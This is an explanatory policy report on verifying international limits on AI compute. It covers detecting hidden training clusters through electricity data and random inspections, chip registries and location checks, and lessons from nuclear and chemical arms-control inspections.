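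A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while a training cluster's is close to 1. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to the 492,000 American buildings of that size in a national model, inspectors would have about 4,000 to visit. The model's own estimate is fewer than ten. Neither figure covers buildings that average 25 to 50 kilowatts, the range that would include a 16-chip cluster with its own meter.

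Utilities already find hidden loads of tens of kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%. Most of the early reduction came from smart meters and analyzing their data. Later, BC Hydro also compared the power entering each part of the network with the power it billed there. That comparison finds stolen electricity, but it would not find a cluster whose operator pays for its power.

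Training also makes a cluster's power rise and fall every few seconds as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data. In tests on recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus, Parshall could often detect this pattern in the power flowing to a building or a section of the campus, though the result depended heavily on the wiring. The method isn't ready for a national search, because one false alarm a day on each of America's 200,000 local distribution lines would give inspectors six million to check each month.

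All of this assumes that the inspectors can trust the meters and that the cluster takes its power from the grid. Parshall mainly considers a private company hiding from its own government, where both assumptions are reasonable. They are much weaker when a government is hiding clusters from foreigners, because it may also control the utilities. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the lines, and only an agreement could give them the right to install them.

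### How many random visits it takes

Grid data can't reliably identify a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that a cluster would go unnoticed if the business used at least five times as much power as the cluster. On that assumption, Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them.

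Suppose K of N possible sites contain a hidden cluster. A single random visit misses all of them with probability 1 − K/N. If inspectors make n visits, and n is small compared with N, the probability that every visit misses is about (1 − K/N)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one cluster is therefore:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of K hidden clusters among N sites, inspectors would need to make about 3N/K visits. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips to finish within two years. With K = 130 and N = 235,000, inspectors would need about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. This agrees with Parshall's figure of under 3,000 a year. Parshall's exact result, 2,649, is slightly lower than 2,700 because it assumes 131 clusters and no repeat visits.

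The number of visits needed falls as the training run gets larger, because a larger run uses more clusters. The table shows Parshall's results for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years.

| Operations in the run | 16-chip clusters | 128-chip clusters | 2,048-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 sites, 24,112 visits a year | 2 sites, 8,239 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
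| 10²⁶ | 131 sites, 2,649 visits | 18 sites, 1,627 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 sites, 267 visits | 174 sites, 181 visits | 12 sites, 77 visits |

Large clusters are easier to find, even when there are few of them, because few businesses use enough power to hide one. The table implies that a cluster of 2,048 chips could be hidden at only about 700 sites. A single site that could complete 10²⁷ operations in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Parshall counts only about fifty American industrial sites that draw enough power to hide such a cluster, and satellites should be able to detect an undisguised site of that size.

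Each entry in the table assumes that inspectors know how large the clusters are. If they don't, they have to search for every size at once, which takes about 6,700 visits a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations and 40,000 for one of 10²⁵. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of the table's entries look feasible.

The table also assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the cluster. If inspectors find it only half the time, a run spread over many sites takes twice as many visits. Screening can also miss clusters. When Parshall tested a simple check for a lasting rise in a building's monthly electricity use, it missed 17–26% of the clusters that should have been conspicuous. Adding those buildings to the search would nearly double the visits for 16-chip clusters. With both corrections, the 2,649 visits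 a year become about 10,000, still a third of OSHA's total.

A low limit on training runs is a bigger problem for random inspections. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip clusters could complete such a run in two years, and inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. Random inspections are therefore a reasonable way to detect a large run split into small pieces, but a poor way to enforce the draft's limit.

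The number of possible sites is American, too. A country with twice as many suitable businesses would need twice as many visits.

### People who know

A hidden data center also needs people to build, supply and run it, and any of them could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible. They expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective because governments have used them before and because people can report things that sensors can't detect, such as who is using the chips and for what. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other human intelligence.

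The chance of a leak depends strongly on how many people know about the site. If each person had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 10% with 20 people and 92% with 500. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the decisions would not be independent. A government can choose loyal staff, tell most of them very little and threaten everyone with the same punishment, so a large project could stay secret much longer than this calculation suggests.

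Splitting a project into small clusters doesn't keep down the number of people involved. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 clusters would need one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and the staff of each host business might also notice the unusual equipment.

Suppliers may know about a site before it opens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal an undeclared one. An investigator could look for orders that don't match any known building. As with chip counts, this method works less well in a country that makes most of the equipment itself.

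Staff movements can provide another clue, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work. If several leading researchers left their jobs and investigators could not identify their new employers, they would have reason to investigate further. But such departures could have many innocent explanations, and a secret project could also use researchers who kept their public jobs. Such evidence is most useful for choosing which sites to photograph or inspect.

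AI may make human sources more valuable but harder to use. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on a CIA website, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and disinformation widespread, which makes well-placed human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. This would be a particular problem in a country that already watches its population closely.

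Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centers, because distributed training lets many small sites work as one, while only a few companies make the chips they all need. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking covered every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for chips a state had hidden before the agreement began.

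## Tracking chips after they are sold

Tracking chips requires a list of them, and the United States has only parts of one. Exporters tell BIS, the American export-control agency, how many chips they are sending abroad and to whom. Adding up these filings gives total shipments over time, but doesn't show which chips are in a particular building today.

### Registries and resale reports

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS keep a central registry of every chip's serial number and owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and rates a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no basic research. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips below 14 nanometers, so a registry could collect serial numbers from those factories.

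Keeping owners' names up to date is harder, because many chips pass through distributors and small resellers before they reach a user. Every unreported resale leaves a wrong name in the registry. American export law also applies to foreign resellers, but BIS would need help from foreign governments to see the resellers' records. Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't responsible for what a reseller does later unless they knew about it. They must, however, ask questions when a deal looks suspicious.

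The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A registry would need a broader rule that covers every resale, because legitimate sales also change who owns the chips.

An auditor could test such records by choosing chips at random and following each one through its export license, air waybill, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as having low effectiveness because smugglers can forge documents. They would use it mainly to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to banned customers.

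### Spot checks

Somebody has to examine the chips to find out whether the paperwork is true. In an on-site inspection, officials compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the records. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly got past such checks with dummy servers and transferred stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that inspectors verify the identity of the company's representatives and make sure the equipment works. A built-in cryptographic key offers stronger proof because it can identify a chip that is switched on and can't be faked with a sticker.

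BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate for inspection, instead of sending inspectors to them. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so a modest number of requests would add little work. Operators at one American supercomputing center, for example, replaced about 0.45% of their 1,056 Nvidia GPUs per year.

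The number of requests needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, not on how many the owner has. If 10% of an owner's chips have gone to China, 29 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% have gone, it takes about 300 requests for the same chance. But an owner could send a different chip with the right serial number, so embassy staff would have to know how to spot a fake.

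Researchers disagree about whether this method is secure enough. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues judged five kinds of method by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing-based location checks met all four requirements.

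| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's requirements, according to Tavenner | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | – | – |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Usable now |
| Video inspection | Medium | No | – |
| Random returns | High | No | – |
| Timing-based location check | High | Yes | Near-term, in software |

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks did. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

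### How location verification works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a record that lets others recognize its signature.
2. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

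The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. The delay then limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip between a server and a chip means the chip is within 500 km of the server. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Measuring from several servers narrows the chip's location to the area within range of all of them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for such a system, describes it as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

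Export controls often require only a rough location for a chip. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in less than 20 milliseconds over ordinary fiber, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A cautious official might set the limit at 13 milliseconds, because radio links and hollow-core fiber carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. The method would struggle to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because ordinary network delays would hide the short distance between them.

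A correct and timely reply proves that something with the chip's key was within that radius, but not exactly where the chip is or what it is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

A slow reply proves little, because an owner can add delay. A chip that doesn't reply could be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in China. Slow and missing replies become more useful if a registry assigns each chip to a site with a landmark nearby. The owner then has to produce fast replies, and BIS can investigate when they stop.

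The check also can't begin until an operator has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect smuggling while the chip is in transit. For that stage, American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

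To make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler has to return a signed reply faster than a signal could travel to China and back. A machine in Singapore could forward the challenge to the real chip, but the extra journey would delay the reply. The smuggler would need to extract the chip's key and copy it to the machine in Singapore, or take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements.

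### Trials and Nvidia's software

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate GPUs they had rented. Their first test used delays between a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, and 30 reference points. Each delay limits how far the machine can be from a reference point, which places it within a circle around that point. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

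Timing replies from the rented machine with a worldwide network of small measuring devices worked much better. For a server with an Nvidia B200, measurements from 168 devices put the location within 44 km of the claimed data center. The closest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the server was at most 79 km away from it. For a server with an older V100, the tightest such limit was 298 km, and the estimated location was within 270 km of the declared site. Accuracy depends heavily on having a measuring device nearby.

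The trial is good evidence for the distance calculation but weaker evidence for the whole system. The measuring devices timed replies from the server's network connection, and the GPU did not sign them. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, using small differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. This "fingerprint" reliably distinguished two GPUs of different models, which is easier than distinguishing thousands of the same model. The rental companies also had no particular reason to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald report that an early prototype of delay-based verification has worked on H100s, using the chips' own keys.

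Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the software lets customers monitor chips across their data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. The location feature times messages to Nvidia's servers and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

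Customers chose whether to install the software, and a smuggler would choose not to. Nvidia later demanded that cloud companies outside the United States prove where their chips are, which gives such checks more force, at least over companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. In July, senators were expected to include it in their version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, when Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the final text should appear in December.

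The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A timing-based location check or periodic on-site audits would qualify, and the department would decide which mechanism to use. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted periodic certifications from American-headquartered companies that their chips were accounted for.

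A signed reply from a chip is much more useful to an analyst counting chips than a certification, because the owner can't easily fake the reply, while a certification is just another declaration. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would give operators time to move chips in or out. The Commerce Department could fix this by making the audits random. The bill's wording also leaves out chips already abroad, unless somebody re-exports or transfers them.

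### Objections from sellers and buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster acknowledges that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

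The direct cost seems small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher annual figure is about $2 for each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Sellers would lose far more if foreign customers stopped trusting their products.

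Customers may worry that a chip that reports its location could also be used to spy on them or be switched off by the US government. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not access the models or data on it. It adds that chip operators already collect more revealing information, including power use and temperature.

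This reply accurately describes the proposed check, but buyers would still have to trust that the firmware does nothing else. Some proposals would go further. Ansari describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location can't be verified, and expects many states to reject any system that gives one government the power to turn off their chips.

In a less intrusive design, neighboring machines regularly confirm that they are still together, as an engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This wouldn't reveal where the machines are, but it also wouldn't catch a smuggler who moved the entire group, as might happen with a large order.

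China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security back doors in the H20. China has also held back imports of the H200, and compulsory tracking would give it another reason to do so. If Chinese companies bought Huawei chips instead, outsiders would be able to track a smaller share of the country's compute. The Center for AI Safety expects tracking to increase trade overall, because BIS could approve more exports if it worried less about diversion.

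A state could also tamper with the chips it has. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's technology for protecting secrets inside its processors. Each AI chip has its own key, so a laboratory that extracts keys physically would have to repeat the work for every chip, but a software flaw could expose many keys at once.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger design, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a separate security processor. An attempt to extract the key could make the chip destroy itself. They estimate that the design would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect, as long as tampering would leave signs that an inspector could find.

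### Which hardware mechanisms are ready

An agreement that limits training would also need evidence of what the chips are doing. Ansari finds that the mechanisms for this are among the least mature.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection, analysis of trade data |
| Near-term | Chip registry, location checks in software |
| Requires research and development | Tamper-resistant location hardware, counting a chip's operations, remote off-switches |
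| Speculative | Built-in limits on links between chips, joint control of training runs by several governments |

Counting operations would be especially useful, since many proposed agreements define a large training run by its number of operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and people with firmware access can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take four more years. If work began in early 2027, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because the scheme depends on a few manufacturers continuing to make most of the world's advanced chips.

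### How much of China's stock tracking could cover

Mainland China had roughly 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2026. Most of it is outside the reach of any American tracking rule.

| Chips | H100e | Could the chips answer a location check? |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 1,780,000 | Only if Beijing agreed to a system for them |
| Legally imported A100s, A800s and AMD chips | 120,000 | Probably not without extra hardware |
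| Legally imported H800s, H20s and H200s | Up to 440,000 | Yes, if their owners installed the software |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | Mostly yes, but their owners have every reason to refuse |

The last two rows add up to about 890,000 H100e, or 32% of the total. That is a technical upper limit, since it assumes that every owner cooperates and that all the smuggled chips are recent enough to have suitable keys. Without Beijing's consent, the practical figure for the existing stock is probably close to zero. Proving that a chip is in China would also require trusted servers in or near the country, because a slow reply to a server elsewhere could come from almost anywhere.

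New sales could raise the share. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and all of them ran a location check, they would make up about 18% of a mainland total that would then be 3.4 million H100e. But Huawei's growing output would reduce that share every year.

Tracking could be more useful for chips outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, mostly in data centers whose owners want to keep buying from Nvidia. Regular replies from those sites would show that the chips had not moved to China, although BIS would still need the operators' records to know who was renting them.

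Tracking all new exports would also improve estimates of future smuggling. Today's estimates depend mainly on a guess about what share of smuggling investigators detect. With a registry and location checks, BIS could calculate how many chips were missing:

missing chips = chips sold − chips answering from registered sites − chips confirmed as broken or in storage

The result would be an upper limit on new diversion, as long as nobody had forged replies, because it would also include chips that stopped replying for legitimate reasons. If operators replaced 0.45% of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips each year, about 27,000 would stop replying, roughly half the number missing in the Megaspeed case. Chips in storage could be a much bigger source of error, as the stockpile in Hong Kong shows, so inspectors would still have to visit warehouses.

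## What arms control teaches about incomplete declarations

A much better count of the chips in mainland China would depend on what Beijing agreed to declare. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with states that declared too little, stopped cooperating or hid whole programs. They filled some of the gaps years later, but not others.

### How the IAEA checks a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use their uranium or plutonium to make them. Nearly all of these countries have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges them to accept IAEA inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the system works. Each state lists its nuclear facilities and reports how much material each one holds. Inspectors then check the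 accounts, much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Uranium records rarely match the measured stock exactly, because some uranium sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors have to judge whether a difference is too big to be an accident. Chips are easier to account for, since they come in whole units with serial numbers. If a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000, inspectors should find exactly 115,000.

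The IAEA decides how thoroughly to inspect by using the "significant quantity", its estimate of how much nuclear material a state needs to make one bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

Critics say a bomb could need as little as an eighth of these amounts. Inspectors try to visit often enough to notice a missing quantity before the state could turn it into a weapon, so they come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. They measure many containers roughly, in case someone has emptied a few, and a random sample precisely, in case someone has taken a little from each. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of detection.

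An agreement on AI would need its own significant quantity. If it banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, one choice would be the number of chips that could finish such a run in a year. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, that is:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 4,000 H100e

This is about 0.14% of the rough total for mainland China at the end of 2026. If 4,000 chips were missing from a declared stock of 500,000, inspectors who checked about 290 at random would have a 90% chance of noticing. But unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which is mostly a matter of physics, the right quantity would keep changing because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Annual visits might also be too rare, since a state that diverted 40,000 H100e could finish the same run in about five weeks.

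Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors measure a container, close it with a seal that shows any tampering, and point a camera at it. If both are undisturbed at the next visit, inspectors can still rely on the old measurement. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Seals and cameras would suit chips in storage, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, better than a working data center, where technicians have to open the racks to replace faulty parts.

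### South Africa: reconstructing past production

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first inventory that October. It had made highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, at a pilot plant from 1978 to 1989. To judge whether the inventory was complete, inspectors had to work out how much the plant had produced in total.

An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into an enriched product and depleted waste, and all the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in one or the other. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and is left with 990 kg of waste. If the waste is 0.3% uranium-235, it contains 3.0 kg, so the product must contain 4.1 kg. If the waste is really 0.2%, the product contains 5.1 kg, a quarter more. The managers of South Africa's enrichment plant had measured their valuable product carefully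 but had no formal program for checking measurements of the waste. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the amount of uranium-235 going in didn't match the amount accounted for in the product and waste.

The inspectors therefore went through the plant's operating records, including its electricity use and which parts of it had been running. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep only five years of records, but it still had many from the mid-1970s. According to a training transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inspectors could assess whether the declaration was complete only because South Africa had kept these older records. After examining many thousands of records, they concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount (IAEA, *The Denuclearization of Africa*, 1993).

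In their 1992 report, inspectors said they had found "no evidence" that South Africa's lists of facilities and material were incomplete. Six months later, the country's president announced that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. The inventory of enriched uranium was accurate, because workers had melted down the cores before the safeguards agreement took effect, but it did not reveal the weapons program. Inspectors had also visited Vastrap, the desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests, but their 1992 report doesn't mention the shafts.

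By the time of the announcement, officials had destroyed most of the program's classified documents. Inspectors could still compare the serial numbers of the remaining parts with the logbooks for each weapon. They could not reconstruct how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used, because the staff had considered it ordinary metal and kept no records of its use.

Chip factories also keep detailed production records. Inspectors with access to the logs of SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, could replace many of the guesses in estimates of Huawei's output. Dies that fail testing would be the equivalent of South Africa's waste. In the earlier example of a 665-square-millimeter die, only 18% of dies were good. If a factory's true yield were 20% and it reported 18%, it could divert a tenth of its good dies by recording them as rejects. The factory would therefore have to keep its rejects,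 and inspectors would have to examine them as well as the finished chips.

South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed, because it had already given up its weapons and had good reason to prove it. The IAEA attributes the result partly to a high degree of cooperation and transparency. A government that was still using its undeclared chips would be much less likely to hand over production logs that revealed them.

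### Iraq: secret work next door, and weapons that no longer existed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly in buildings next to the ones they inspected. According to Baker, Iraq came close to making a bomb, and the program was discovered only because Iraq lost the war.

The inspectors were checking the material at known facilities, as their agreement with Iraq required. The diplomats who designed these agreements around 1970 had reportedly assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, and that few states could build a complete set of them anyway. Iran, Libya and Syria later built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing. Yet Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility covered by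 such an agreement. States that wanted to cheat avoided the inspected sites, and someone cheating on a chip agreement would probably do the same by leaving chips out of the declaration.

In response to Iraq, the IAEA created the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. Those that do must report more, including other buildings on nuclear sites and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country, though a state that can't provide access may offer a nearby location instead. At first, inspectors may only take samples at these other locations, by wiping surfaces with a cloth and looking for particles of nuclear material. At three suspected sites in Iran, they found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

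Chips leave no such particles. Inspectors may find only power and cooling equipment, which could belong to any data center, if the servers have been trucked away before they arrive. They would have to know where to go and get there quickly. Even the IAEA finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker. An undeclared nuclear plant is strong evidence of wrongdoing, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one. But companies have many commercial reasons to keep quiet about a data center, so an undeclared one would be weak evidence unless an agreement had required its owner to declare it.

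The rules on equipment factories would be easier to adapt, because all advanced chips come from a small number of plants. If inspectors knew how many chips a country had produced, they would at least know how many they had to find.

A false declaration can also help inspectors by giving them specific claims to test. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the stated use in the shipping documents was acid filtration. Syria canceled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. A country that left a data center out of its declaration might similarly have to explain why it had bought so many transformers and cooling towers.

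Iraq also showed that a country can fail to account for weapons it no longer has. After the Gulf War, it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records. When UN inspectors returned in late 2002, they could not match what Iraq had made with what it could show it had destroyed. The American government cited the difference as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles.

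The same problem could arise with chips that break. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that one American supercomputing center recorded, a stock of 500,000 chips would lose 2,250 a year. If an honest owner scrapped them unobserved, after two years 4,500 chips would be unaccounted for, more than the 4,000 suggested above as a significant quantity. Owners who wanted inspectors to believe them would have to keep the broken chips.

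### Iran: what happens when monitoring stops

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed some IAEA cameras in June 2022. Inspectors kept visiting declared enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there. But the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was building, because some of the removed cameras had monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential IAEA report of November 13, 2026. The agency can't verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. It is especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared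 on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The declaration is almost useless without a visit, and seventeen months later the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

Inspections show little sign of resuming soon. Nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on February 28, 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, though it reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allow. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA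 to let inspections resume*).

If inspectors return, they will have to measure the uranium again. They may find that some of it is missing, but they will have an earlier figure to compare it with. They have no such figure for the centrifuges that Iran made without monitoring.

Chips are more like the centrifuges. If Huawei produces as much in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates, inspectors who lost access to the factories for one month would miss about 73,000 H100e, eighteen times the significant quantity suggested above. China's withdrawal from the TOP500 caused a similar but much less serious loss, because the list had never been complete.

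Old gaps in the record matter less for chips, because new chips soon make up most of a country's stock. A missing batch from 2022 would barely affect a comparison between two countries in 2028, but it could still let a country break a fixed limit. For example, 4,000 H100e of old chips, if they still worked, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, though the electricity bill would be larger than with new chips.

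### New START: an inspection system that ended

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each side regularly told the other where its missiles and bombers were, and could inspect up to 18 times a year to check. Because the data covered each base separately, a single visit could expose a false declaration. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but a soft cover hid the warheads' design. An inspector at a data center would need to count chips without seeing the models running on them.

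Eighteen inspections a year were useful because missiles are large and each country kept them at a limited number of known bases. China's National Data Administration monitors 1,129 computing facilities. At 18 a year, inspectors would take more than 60 years to visit them all.

Two earlier treaties between the countries used a method that might suit chips better. Teams of 30 monitors lived near three missile assembly plants and checked everything leaving the sites that was large enough to contain a banned missile. A chip fits in a pocket, so monitors at a chip factory would have to count chips on the packaging and testing lines instead of at the gate. They would have few factories to cover. However, the New START negotiators dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

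Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, ending the data exchanges too, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. That week, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way.

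Nothing had replaced the inspections by December. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps toward limits. China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

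Washington and Moscow now have to rely on spies and on national technical means, such as satellites. National technical means were the only formal way to verify the first American–Soviet arms treaties, so relying on them is tolerable for counting missile silos. They would be much worse for counting chips, because satellite surveys miss most of them. If an AI agreement collapsed, both sides would lose most of what they knew about new chips within a few years.

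### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, citing a 2021 source, reports that inspectors have never carried out one of these inspections, though in principle they are an excellent way to look for undeclared facilities.

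One likely reason is that a challenge is a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a challenge in return. The possibility of a challenge may still deter cheating, but nobody can tell whether it does from a record with no inspections.

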